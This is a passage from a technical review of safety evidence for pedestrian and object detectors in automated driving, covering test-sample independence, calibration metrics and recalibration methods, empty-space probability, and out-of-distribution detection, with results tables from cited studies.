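A detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Consecutive frames show the same people in the same clothes and light, a car at 40 km/h moves only 1.1 metres between frames, and a trained network always gives the same output for the same image. More frames of the same pedestrian can slightly improve an estimate of the frame miss rate, but not an estimate of how often whole encounters fail, because each encounter has only one outcome.

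Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show that the choice of unit can strongly affect how often tests give a definite answer. They used KITTI and nuScenes, another public driving dataset, to test whether limits on false detections by lidar detectors still held when conditions changed. They reached a definite answer in 168 of 240 comparisons when they counted each frame as a unit, but in only 5 when they counted each recorded sequence as one.

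Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate per sequence is below 1% would take at least 299 error-free sequences. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences of about 20 seconds each, and the KITTI validation set has 45 drives. Each nuScenes test split contained at most 12 rain scenes, and even a detector that made no errors in 12 scenes could be shown only to have a failure rate in rain below about 22%. Even whole sequences may not be fully independent, since some nuScenes scenes come from the same continuous recording, with the same vehicle, day and weather.

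The same objection applies to the stopped-car example, because Salay and colleagues calculated their upper bounds as if all 67 crowded frames were independent observations. If those frames came from a few drives, even the 11.0% bound would be too low.

Spacing the frames out reduces duplication, but the amount of data needed is still enormous. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, estimated how many labelled frames it would take to show directly that perception is safer than human driving in Germany. They took one frame every 1 to 10 metres and required the automated car to be 10 to 100 times safer than a human driver. Their lowest estimate was 1.5 trillion frames, which would cost about €1.16 trillion to label, a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. They kept apparently empty frames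 because some fatal crashes have happened in situations that people would consider harmless.

### Can simulation, targeted scenarios or decomposition reduce the burden?

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing and found that none could replace it completely. They describe their ratings as subjective, but each method depends on assumptions that need their own evidence.

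Simulation can produce millions of encounters cheaply. To use them as evidence about a detector, engineers must assume that it misses simulated people as often, and for as long at a time, as real ones, and that the simulator generates difficult situations at realistic rates. Betschinske and colleagues judged virtual road testing not yet ready for this use. Simulation is better suited to studying what happens after a miss. Salay and colleagues suggest inserting series of misses into simulated drives and counting the crashes. This requires a good model of the car and traffic but no realistic images.

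Targeted scenarios save time by skipping uneventful driving. A test team can stage a pedestrian crossing at night hundreds of times instead of waiting for one to appear. The team can turn the results into a rate of harm only if it knows how often each scenario occurs on the road and its list of scenarios is nearly complete. Salay and colleagues point to a US list that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, but those crashes involved human drivers, and a detector may fail in situations that people handle easily.

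The number of conditions to test also grows quickly. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a grid of camera problems, such as scratches, dirt and low light, with a detection requirement for each combination. Combining problems only within each of the grid's five groups gives 252 cases. Also combining them across groups, such as a scratched lens in low light, would give about 81 million.

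Testers cannot safely assume that a vehicle will perform equally well in similar conditions. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu tested pedestrian warnings in 11 vehicles on a track, with four pedestrian movements and three kinds of lighting. Some vehicles behaved inconsistently across combinations of movement and lighting, and no trend held for all 11. A vehicle that passes with a crossing pedestrian in daylight may therefore do worse at night or with a pedestrian walking away.

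Decomposition is the most precise of these shortcuts. In the invented example, it replaced 30 million hours of waiting for severe collisions with 300,000 hours of counting missed encounters. The saving comes entirely from the two factors of 1 in 10, so someone has to establish both for this car and these roads. If each factor is estimated at 97.5% confidence, their product is guaranteed only 95% confidence. Data from an older vehicle can help estimate a factor that doesn't depend on the system, but Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to correct the data for a factor that does. Redundant channels could reduce testing much further if they rarely fail together.

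## Does the confidence score mean what it says?

A fixed confidence threshold works as long as correct boxes tend to score higher than incorrect ones. But if software combines detections from several sensors, or brakes harder for higher-scoring detections, a score of 0.9 has to mean that about 90% of such boxes are correct. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match the observed share of correct boxes in this way.

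### Measuring calibration error

Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, define perfect calibration as

P(correct | score = p, class, box position and size) = p

for every score, class, position and size, where "correct" depends on class and IoU, as it does for average precision (AP).

To measure how far a detector falls short, they sort its boxes into bins with similar scores and compare each bin's precision with its average score. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

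D-ECE = sum over bins of (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |precision in bin − average score in bin|

Their full version also divides the boxes by position and size, but most later papers bin them by score alone. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100 and report it in percentage points.

Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.9, and 820 of them are correct. The D-ECE is |0.82 − 0.90| = 0.08, or 8 points. Changing all the scores to 0.82 reduces it to zero. But suppose that 200 of the boxes are small and correct only half the time, while the other 800 are large and correct 90% of the time:

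| | 200 small boxes | 800 large boxes | D-ECE, score bins only | D-ECE, score and size bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.50 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Gap at a score of 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gap at a score of 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.128 |

The change made the detector perfectly calibrated overall but worse calibrated when boxes are grouped by size. The scores for large boxes had been accurate and became inaccurate, while the error in the scores for small boxes fell by only a fifth.

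In this example, the scores of the small boxes are too high, which could lead to needless braking. It is more dangerous for small boxes to score too low, because a threshold will then discard correct boxes around distant people.

### Errors that depend on size and position

Küppers and colleagues found both kinds of dependence in real detectors. For R-FCN, a two-stage detector, the calibration error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping into the road often first appears. They also recalibrated three detectors on COCO images, once using the score alone and once using the size of the box as well. The table gives the D-ECE with bins for score, width and height, in points:

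| | Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | R-FCN (two-stage) | SSD (single-pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 18.3 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| Recalibrated by score alone | 5.2 | 4.3 | 10.7 |
| Recalibrated by score and size (best method) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

Recalibrating by score alone hardly helped SSD, an early single-pass detector. An engineer who checked only the ordinary detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) would have missed this, because that error fell to 1.3 points or less for all three detectors.

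*The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2021) proves that such a bias also lowers a detector's expected AP. Expected AP is highest when boxes are ranked by their true probability of being correct. In the example above, all 1,000 boxes tie at 0.9, so picking 800 of them by score gives an expected precision of 0.82. Ranking the large boxes first would raise that to 0.90.

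Their first attempt at a correction backfired. They used histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed precision of its bin, separately for three box sizes. This erased the order within each bin and reduced the AP of CenterNet, a single-pass detector, from 40.1 to 35.7. A smoother version that preserved the order raised it to 40.4. They then fitted the smoother correction to nine detectors on COCO's training images and measured AP on its test images:

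| Detector | Type | AP before | AP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet, small | single-pass | 29.7 | 30.3 |
| DETR | single-pass | 39.9 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv3 | single-pass | 27.8 | 28.1 |
| CenterNet, large | single-pass | 40.2 | 40.5 |
| SSD300 | single-pass | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| RetinaNet | single-pass | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| YOLOv5X | single-pass | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| CenterNet2 | two-stage | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | 42.0 | 41.9 |

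The correction helped four of the seven single-pass detectors and neither of the two-stage ones. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a two-stage network is less prone to the bias because it proposes regions and scores them in separate steps. Accuracy could also explain much of the pattern. They found that the correction generally helps larger and more accurate networks less, and the four most accurate detectors in the table, two of them single-pass, gained nothing. AP also changes only when the order of the detections changes, so a detector whose AP doesn't improve can still have badly calibrated small boxes, as Faster R-CNN did in the earlier experiment.

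### Should the score also describe how well the box fits?

Under D-ECE, a correct box that barely reaches the required IoU counts the same as a perfect one. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, introduced a localisation-aware error (LaECE), in which the score should match precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes:

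LaECE for one class = sum over bins of (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |precision × average IoU − average score|

The final figure is the average over all classes. If 82% of the boxes in a bin are correct and those boxes have an average IoU of 0.80, their score should be 0.82 × 0.80, or about 0.66.

*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) drops the minimum IoU from LaECE. In the resulting version, LaECE₀, the score should equal the expected IoU. A box with an IoU of 0.48 should then score 0.48, whereas under LaECE with the usual minimum of 0.50 it should score 0. *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) fits these definitions into one framework by letting the user choose a function that turns IoU into a degree of correctness.

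Including how well the box fits makes the confidence score harder to act on. A score of 0.5 could mean that there is certainly a person but the box fits loosely, or that the box would fit a person perfectly but there may be no one there. A car should brake in the first case and may reasonably wait for another frame in the second.

One confidence score cannot serve both purposes well. When Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated a detector for D-ECE, its D-ECE was 1.3 points but its LaECE was 15.7. Recalibrating it for LaECE instead lowered LaECE to 8.9 but raised D-ECE to 10.2. Engineers therefore have to decide what the score should mean before they recalibrate.

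The choice of correctness metric matters most for small objects. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied YOLOv8-s on infrared drone images in which the smallest people are about 4 pixels wide and 12 tall. Shifting a box that size by 2 pixels sideways and 1 pixel vertically cuts its IoU to 0.30, although it still overlaps the person. Training the detector to give lower scores to boxes with a low IoU made calibration worse, raising the LaECE from 6.9 to 7.6 points for people who stood out least from the background. Replacing IoU with a distance measure that doesn't penalise small boxes more for the same shift gave better results, although some of those results were scored with that same measure.

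Some of the 100 incorrect small boxes in the example above might thus be accurate enough for a braking decision. Before correcting a size bias, a team should check whether it comes from the detector or from the IoU rule.

### Recalibrating a trained detector

Post-hoc methods leave the network unchanged and fit a function that converts its scores into better ones, using labelled images that the network did not train on. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the logit of a score, which is ln(p / (1 − p)):

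- Temperature scaling divides the logit by one number, T, and converts the result back into a score. A T of 1.45 turns 0.90 into 0.82. It always leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so it cannot help if boxes with that score are correct only 30% of the time.
- Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all the scores up or down.
- Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It fits whatever curve best matches the data, provided that a higher old score never gets a lower new one. If boxes at 0.6 are correct 50% of the time and an equal number at 0.7 only 40%, it gives both groups 0.45.

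None of these methods can rank a lower-scoring box above a higher-scoring one of the same class. In the street scene, temperature scaling with T = 1.45 raises the child's box from 0.22 to 0.29 and the signpost's from 0.24 to 0.31, so both pass the threshold of 0.25. Lowering the threshold to 0.17 without rescaling the scores would have done the same. Recalibration by score alone therefore makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it doesn't help the detector tell children from signposts. Recalibration by size can change the ranking, so it can raise AP.

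Training-time methods instead add a penalty for poor calibration to the network's loss. The method in *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023), for example, raises the scores of correct boxes and lowers those of incorrect ones. *Cal-DETR* (2023) applies a training-time method to DETR-family detectors. Both papers report lower calibration errors than post-hoc baselines. Popordanoska and colleagues object that the penalties in several earlier methods do not converge to the true calibration error even with unlimited data, and they propose one that does.

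Kuzucu and colleagues argue that the usual comparison between the two approaches is unfair to post-hoc methods. They make four criticisms:

- Papers typically measure calibration on boxes that score above 0.30 but AP on the top 100 boxes per image. No deployed system uses both sets.
- A fixed threshold of 0.30 favours some detectors. Cal-DETR had the lowest D-ECE at that threshold, but temperature scaling did much better at all the others.
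- Researchers often fit the post-hoc method on images from a different dataset. For detectors trained on COCO, they used Objects365.
- Some baselines had too little training. On Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, longer training on larger images cut the D-ECE of an ordinary Deformable DETR from 13.8 to 2.9 points. Cal-DETR reached 4.0 with the same training.

To test the third point, they split COCO's validation images in two, fitted isotonic regression on one part and tested on the other. The detector was again Deformable DETR:

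| Method | Images used for recalibration | D-ECE (points) | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR (training-time) | – | 8.7 | 44.4 |
| Isotonic regression | Objects365 | 14.2 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression | COCO | 1.3 | 44.1 |

With matching images, isotonic regression beat Cal-DETR by 7.4 points, and Platt scaling did slightly better, at 0.9. Isotonic regression was worse than no recalibration when the images came from the other dataset. The result therefore supports post-hoc methods only for teams with labelled images from the conditions in which their detector will run.

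*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that post-hoc recalibration greatly reduced the calibration error of every detector on every dataset it tested, and that isotonic regression outperformed Platt scaling. Zhang and Su found that isotonic regression further improved calibration when applied after their own training-time method.

### Are single-pass detectors worse calibrated?

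Kuzucu and colleagues also recalibrated 14 detectors on COCO. Nine of them share the same backbone, which makes them the fairest comparison. The table gives their LaECE₀ in points:

| Type | Detectors | Before | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass, convolutional | PAA, ATSS, GFL, VFNet | 13.7–19.1 | 7.7–8.5 |
| Two-stage | Faster R-CNN, RS R-CNN | 19.7–27.0 | 8.1–8.6 |
| DETR family | Deformable DETR, UP-DETR, DINO | 12.7–34.4 | 7.7–8.9 |

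Before recalibration, the convolutional single-pass detectors were better calibrated than the two-stage ones, but recalibration removed most of the difference. The number of stages is a poor guide to calibration, since the DETR family contained both the best and the worst calibrated detectors before recalibration. The training loss may matter more. Popordanoska and colleagues note that RetinaNet and FCOS, the two single-pass detectors in their own study, use focal loss, which is known to help calibration.

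None of the 14 detectors is a YOLO model. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) left out conventional single-pass detectors because they do not output one set of probabilities across all classes. The comparison also averages over boxes of every size, which could hide the kind of error that SSD had. A team with a YOLO detector therefore has to measure the detector's calibration itself, by box size and at the threshold the team intends to use.

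### Missed objects have no score

Calibration describes only the boxes that a detector outputs. Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector outputs 100 boxes labelled "pedestrian" whose scores add up to 82. About 82 of those boxes will be correct, but the images may contain 85 pedestrians or 200. Küppers and colleagues chose precision over recall because a missed object has no score.

Choosing the confidence threshold that minimizes D-ECE could make a detector more dangerous. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) tried every threshold on four DETR-family detectors and found that D-ECE was lowest when the threshold was close to 1.0. At that setting, the detector outputs only a few near-certain boxes and misses almost everything else.

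The proposed object-level calibration error averages over real objects instead. For each object, it averages the class probabilities of the output boxes that overlap the object enough, then computes the squared error. An object with no such box gets an error of 1. By this measure, the best threshold was about 0.3 for Cal-DETR and about 0.5 for UP-DETR.

This measure can still fail to penalize a missed person in a crowd, because it lets one box count for several objects. In the street scene with three people, the only remaining box scores 0.90 and fits the adult in front. At a required IoU of 0.75, the errors for the three people are 0.01, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. At 0.50, the same box also counts for the adult behind, whom it overlaps with an IoU of 0.71, so the average falls to 0.34 even though the system has still reported only one person.

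Park and colleagues also show that a low score from these detectors is ambiguous. Because training penalises duplicates, the network gives only one box per object a realistic score and pushes the others towards zero, even when they fit well. A "person" box with a score of 0.05 could surround a doubtful shape on a billboard, or it could be a duplicate box around an obvious pedestrian.

In fog, a detector can get much worse while its confidence scores stay about as reliable. Kuzucu and colleagues tested Deformable DETR on Cityscapes after calibrating its scores with isotonic regression. Its calibration error (LaECE₀) was 9.0 points on the original images and 10.0 on versions with artificial fog, while a combined measure of misses, false detections and badly fitting boxes worsened from 56.8 to 69.5. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites this result and points out that thresholds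 tuned in normal conditions don't guarantee any particular miss rate in other conditions.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, reports that calibration often breaks down, and to different degrees for different classes and object sizes. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that even in familiar conditions, better-calibrated scores do not by themselves guarantee a particular miss rate. Such a guarantee requires separate statistical methods.

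### Estimating whether the road is empty

A vehicle can drive ahead safely only if the space in front of it is free, but an ordinary detector gives no probability that it is. If the detector outputs no box there, the road may be empty or the detector may have missed someone. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) presents a detector that directly estimates the probability that the space is free.

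Their network outputs a density for every pixel, which represents how many object centres to expect there. Adding up the density over a region A gives the expected number of centres in it, Λ(A). They treat the centres as a Poisson process, a standard model for points scattered at random, in which

P(no object centre in A) = exp(−Λ(A)).

If the density over a stretch of road adds up to 0.05, the probability that it contains no object centre is e^(−0.05), or about 95%. The training loss rises with the total density over the image and falls with the logarithm of the density at each real centre, so the network learns from empty areas as well as objects.

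A region that contains no object's centre may still contain part of an object, such as a pedestrian's legs. The full model therefore also predicts the width and height of objects and calculates the probability that no box overlaps the region, which is much closer to what path planning requires.

Riedlinger and colleagues tested both versions on Cityscapes with 50 random rectangles per image. They compared them with semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class, by multiplying the probabilities that each pixel is road. For rectangles of 1,000 pixels, the calibration errors in points were:

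| Network | Segmentation: all pixels are road | No object centre | No overlapping box |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 22.5 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| HRNet | 14.4 | 0.2 | 10.5 |
| SegFormer | 5.9 | 0.2 | 7.4 |

Segmentation does badly partly because multiplying the pixel probabilities treats the pixels as independent. Even if each of 1,000 pixels has a 99.9% chance of being road, the product is only 37%. The three columns also cover different questions, so their errors are not strictly comparable. The very low errors are only for the question about centres. For overlapping boxes, the SegFormer version had a larger error than segmentation, and on VisDrone, a set of aerial images, the error reached 23 points for the smallest rectangles.

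Even the errors of 0.2 and 0.3 don't show that the new detector can recognise occupied rectangles. Riedlinger and colleagues derived similar probabilities from Faster R-CNN and CenterNet by treating their grid scores as independent, and report a calibration error of 99.15 points for both. An error that large implies that the two detectors gave almost every rectangle close to no chance of being empty, when over 99% were in fact empty. A model that assigned every rectangle a 99% chance of being empty would therefore also have had an error below 1 point, without recognising a single occupied one. Measuring how well the new detector recognises occupied rectangles would require testing it on them separately.

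The new design also loses some accuracy and speed. Its AP on Cityscapes was between 49.4 and 55.5, compared with 59.3 for Faster R-CNN and 57.1 for CenterNet, and the DeepLabv3+ version ran at 16 images per second, compared with 29 for a Faster R-CNN of similar size. The same network both finds the objects and estimates the empty space. If it has never learned to recognise a person in a wheelchair, it will probably predict a low density where that person is, and so a high probability that the road is empty.

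## What does a detector do with unfamiliar objects and conditions?

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the detector's training data. It can still be inside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the car is designed for. For example, a person in a wheelchair may be unfamiliar to a detector even on streets where the car is supposed to drive. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate the difference with traffic signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, so the safety case doesn't cover it. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, and the safety case has to cover it even if the detector never learned to recognize it.

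Unfamiliar inputs cause three kinds of error:

- The detector puts a box around an unknown object and gives it a known label, often with a high score, such as "horse" for a giraffe.
- The detector treats an unknown object as background and outputs no box.
- The detector misses an object of a class it knows because of fog, darkness, distance or an unusual appearance.

Confusing a giraffe with a horse may do no harm if the car brakes for both, although in the Tempe crash wrong labels led to wrong predicted paths. If the detector draws no box around an object, the rest of the system has nothing to react to.

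### How training leads to these errors

During training, every candidate box has a target for each class, which is 1 if the candidate belongs to a labelled object of that class and 0 otherwise. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss, a candidate with a target of 0 and a score of s adds −ln(1 − s) to the loss.

If the training images contain wheelie bins but "bin" is not one of the classes, nobody draws boxes around them. A score of 0.9 on a bin then adds 2.3 to the loss, while a score of 0.01 adds only 0.01, so training teaches the network to ignore bins. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about every kind of object that the training labels leave out.

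If the training images contain no giraffes, training does not directly control how the detector scores one. The network can only apply the features it learned for known classes. A giraffe has four long legs and a coat, so the network may give "horse" a high score, and an ordinary detector has no "unknown" class to choose instead. An object that resembles none of the known classes is more likely to be classified as background.

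Detectors miss known objects for a different reason. The loss is an average over the training images, so the network needs only the cues that work in those images, and training does little to make it learn backup cues. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RT-SDGOD*, covered or blurred parts of objects that transformer detectors had found with high confidence. The score fell sharply when they covered the region the detector relied on most, but hardly changed when they covered a random region of similar size. Fog or rain can hide the same details. The network then probably defaults to a low score, because almost all candidates in a training image have a target of 0.

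### Losses at night, in fog and in rain

Zhang and colleagues trained nine real-time detectors on 19,395 road images from clear days, then tested them in other conditions. The table gives average precision (AP) at an IoU of 0.5 for four of them, and the share of objects that RF-DETR missed:

| | Clear day | Clear night | Fog by day | Rain at dusk | Rain at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-L | 62.7 | 48.1 | 43.0 | 40.1 | 22.4 |
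| YOLOv13-L | 61.8 | 47.3 | 42.2 | 40.4 | 23.1 |
| D-FINE-L | 63.1 | 49.4 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 23.2 |
| RF-DETR-L | 68.6 | 56.4 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 33.5 |
| Objects missed by RF-DETR-L | 8.6% | 11.9% | 28.6% | 16.9% | 26.7% |

In rain at night, YOLOv12 lost almost two-thirds of its AP and RF-DETR lost half. AP is again a poor indicator of how many objects a detector misses. RF-DETR had a far higher AP in fog than in night rain, yet it missed slightly more objects in fog.

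When Zhang and colleagues gradually worsened the conditions, misses kept rising, wrong labels stayed rare and false detections fell slightly. An engineer watching the output for anything strange would notice little, because the main change is that boxes disappear.

These losses occur when training leaves out a condition. A manufacturer would normally include images from rain and darkness, so its detector should lose less. Better training helps even without such images. Zhang and colleagues trained RF-DETR to use more parts of each object, which reduced its misses in night rain from 26.7% to 21.6% without slowing it down.

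### Familiar objects in unusual places

An object can look exactly as it did in training and still disappear because of its surroundings. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, pasted objects from COCO photographs onto other backgrounds and ran five detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25:

| Detector | Change in misses | Change in false detections |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% |
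| D-FINE-L | +152% | −33% |
| YOLO26-M | +159% | −48% |
| RF-DETR-L | +184% | −53% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% |

The changes are relative to each detector's own results on the original images, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. A few more misses can be a large percentage increase for a detector that missed few objects at first. AP can also fall only slightly when misses rise sharply. YOLO26's AP fell by about 7% while its misses more than doubled.

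Lowering the threshold recovered only part of the loss. On the backgrounds least typical for the object, the share of objects with any well-placed candidate box, whatever its score, fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. Unlike the child in the street scene, who had a box with a score of 0.22, many of these objects had no usable box.

Pasted objects may look artificial, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also examined unaltered photographs. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical settings than in average ones. In a separate test, shrinking an object within its own scene, which roughly imitates distance, raised misses by 106% on average. Rotating it raised them by 94%, so a motorcycle lying on its side may be harder to detect than an upright one.

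Additional training data can reduce this dependence. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO with about 11,000 altered images, roughly 9% of the original number. Misses on ordinary images fell by 9% to 21%, depending on the alteration.

An attacker could also exploit these weaknesses by changing an object or its surroundings so that the detector misses it. SOTIF does not cover deliberate attacks, which fall under cybersecurity, so a safety case has to address them separately.

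### Do two stages help in unfamiliar conditions?

The fairest comparison comes from Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*. They collected 6,782 images of COCO's 80 classes in six unusual forms: bad weather, paintings, handicrafts, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. They then gave Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and RetinaNet, a single-pass one, the same backbones and a consistent training set-up. Each cell gives the AP of Faster R-CNN first and RetinaNet second:

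| Backbone | Ordinary COCO | COCO-O, all six forms | COCO-O, bad weather only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 37.4 / 36.5 | 16.4 / 16.6 | 25.1 / 25.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 39.4 / 38.5 | 19.1 / 19.0 | 30.3 / 30.2 |
| Swin-T | 42.5 / 41.4 | 21.1 / 20.6 | 34.2 / 33.7 |
| PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 / 44.6 | 24.9 / 25.2 | 37.8 / 38.9 |

With the same backbone, the two designs differ by at most 0.5 points on COCO-O as a whole. Replacing ResNet-50 with PVTv2-B2 adds more than 8 points to either. COCO-O's tattoos and sketches have little relevance to driving, but its weather images show the same pattern. Examining each region a second time therefore gave no clear protection against unfamiliar conditions.

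Mao and colleagues also found that early detection transformers did worse on COCO-O than their AP on ordinary COCO predicted. The original DETR's AP fell from 42.0 on COCO to 17.1 on COCO-O. Newer detection transformers no longer show a clear disadvantage. The five detectors that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested, three of them recent, all lost between 49.6% and 50.8% of their AP on COCO-O. *RT-DETR-World* (2026) introduces a transformer detector whose small version scored 34.9 on COCO-O, 7.6 points more than the large version of YOLO-World, despite a lower AP on ordinary COCO. The detector's design may not explain its higher score, because Mao and colleagues warn that detectors with very large training sets may already have seen similar images.

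### Scoring boxes for unfamiliarity

A detector can label a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, so the confidence score is not a reliable warning of unknown objects. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a second number for each box that measures how well the box's contents match the known classes. Some methods calculate it from the class scores and others from the network's internal features. SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system built on a YOLO detector, has an anomaly detector for this purpose.

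Researchers usually report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a random box from the known set is scored as more familiar than a random box from the unknown set. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, introduced a method called PLUM. It leaves the detector unchanged and works in four steps:

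1. **Describe the box.** PLUM takes the feature map from the last stage of the backbone, samples it on a 7 × 7 grid inside the box and averages the samples. With a ResNet-50 backbone, this gives a list of 2,048 numbers. PLUM rescales the list to a length of 1 and calls it z.
2. **Measure the distance to the known classes.** From the detector's boxes on training images, PLUM has already calculated an average list μ for each class and a matrix Σ that describes how the lists vary around those averages. The distance is the smallest value of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) over all classes. This formula, the squared Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to a deviation in directions where known objects vary little.
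3. **Find comparable boxes.** PLUM sorts boxes into eight groups, by four levels of size and by whether they touch the edge of the image. It also corrects the distance for any remaining trend with size inside each group.
4. **Rank the box within its group.** If the group has n reference boxes from training images and m of them are at least as far from the known classes, the rank is (m + 1) / (n + 1). A box with a rank below 0.05 counts as unknown.

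If only 1 of 999 reference boxes is at least as far away, the rank is 2 / 1,000, or 0.002. PLUM gave this rank to a giraffe that Faster R-CNN had labelled "horse" with a confidence of 0.96, and gave a rank of 0.92 to a real horse.

The grouping corrects a bias much like the one that box size causes in confidence scores. Known objects can look unusual merely because their boxes are small or the edge of the image cuts them off. On the driving dataset BDD100K, a single limit meant to flag 5% of known objects flagged none in one group and 36.6% in another. With PLUM, the share flagged in each group ranged from 2.6% to 5.8%. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 classes, grouping and the size correction raised the average AUROC from 74.2% to 93.0%.

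The choice of layer matters as much. Later layers serve only to find and separate the known classes, so they may discard the information that distinguishes a giraffe from a horse. When Lee and colleagues applied the same method to the last hidden layer of Faster R-CNN's classifier, the average AUROC on PASCAL VOC was only 65.0%.

They tested PLUM on Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, but not on any YOLO model. Each cell gives Faster R-CNN first and Deformable DETR second:

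| Known classes | Unknown objects | AUROC (%) | Unknown boxes accepted as known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 91.5 / 90.7 | 44 / 43 |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 94.5 / 95.1 | 29 / 26 |
| BDD100K | COCO | 95.1 / 93.0 | 24 / 37 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 97.5 / 95.8 | 14 / 19 |

The last column assumes a limit that accepts 95% of known boxes. For comparison, using Faster R-CNN's highest class score as the OOD score gives AUROCs of 76% to 83%.

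A system with an AUROC above 90% can still make many errors. In the first row, over 40% of the unknown boxes pass as known. False alarms are also a problem when unknown objects are rare. The third row's test on Faster R-CNN had 206,339 boxes from the known set and 2,382 from the unknown set. Flagging 5% of the first group and 76% of the second would give about 10,300 false alarms and 1,800 correct warnings, so about 85% of all warnings would be false.

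PLUM has a mathematical bound on false alarms, but not on how many unknown objects pass as known. If a new box around a known object is statistically interchangeable with the n reference boxes, every position in the ranking is equally likely, so the chance of a rank of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. The bound holds only approximately because the reference boxes come from images on which the detector trained.

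### Flaws in the standard benchmark

The pairings in the table come from the standard benchmark for this task. It counts every box on an image from the known set as known and every box on an image from the unknown set as unknown, which is valid only if the unknown images contain no known objects. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) inspected the unknown images and found people or parts of people in 106 and dining tables in 142, although both are PASCAL VOC classes. If a detector correctly labels one of those people, the benchmark still counts the box as unknown and penalizes an OOD score that accepts it.

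The known and unknown images also come from different datasets, so a score can separate them based on image differences unrelated to the objects. Lee and colleagues checked for this with boxes of empty background, for which AUROC should be 50%. PLUM reached 73.5% with PASCAL VOC and OpenImages, so part of its success on that pairing may come from differences between the images. On the other three pairings, its AUROC was within 6 points of 50%.

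SAFE, an earlier method that trains a small network on the detector's features, was off by up to 44 points. When Lee and colleagues also took the known objects from COCO, so that both sets came from the same source, SAFE's AUROC fell by 28 points, while PLUM's changed by less than 1 point.

Even the position of the boxes can indicate whether an image is from the unknown set. Deformable DETR placed 2.7% of its boxes against the edge of the image on BDD100K and about a third on the unknown images, so edge contact alone gives an AUROC of about 65%.

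The benchmark's most serious flaw for safety is that it ignores objects the detector doesn't box. Faster R-CNN, trained on BDD100K, output no boxes on 59% of the OpenImages test images, and those images don't affect AUROC, whatever they contain.

Montoya and colleagues therefore removed the known objects and counted what happened to each labelled unknown object. They also sorted the images by how closely they resemble the training data. The table shows the results for YOLOv8 on unknown objects from COCO, using an OOD score based on internal features:

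| Unknown objects | Flagged as unknown | Given a known label | No matching box | Best AUROC of any score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near (trained on PASCAL VOC) | 18.8% | 24.9% | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Far (trained on PASCAL VOC) | 12.7% | 11.4% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| Farther (trained on BDD100K) | 4.8% | 0.1% | 95.1% | 98.2% |

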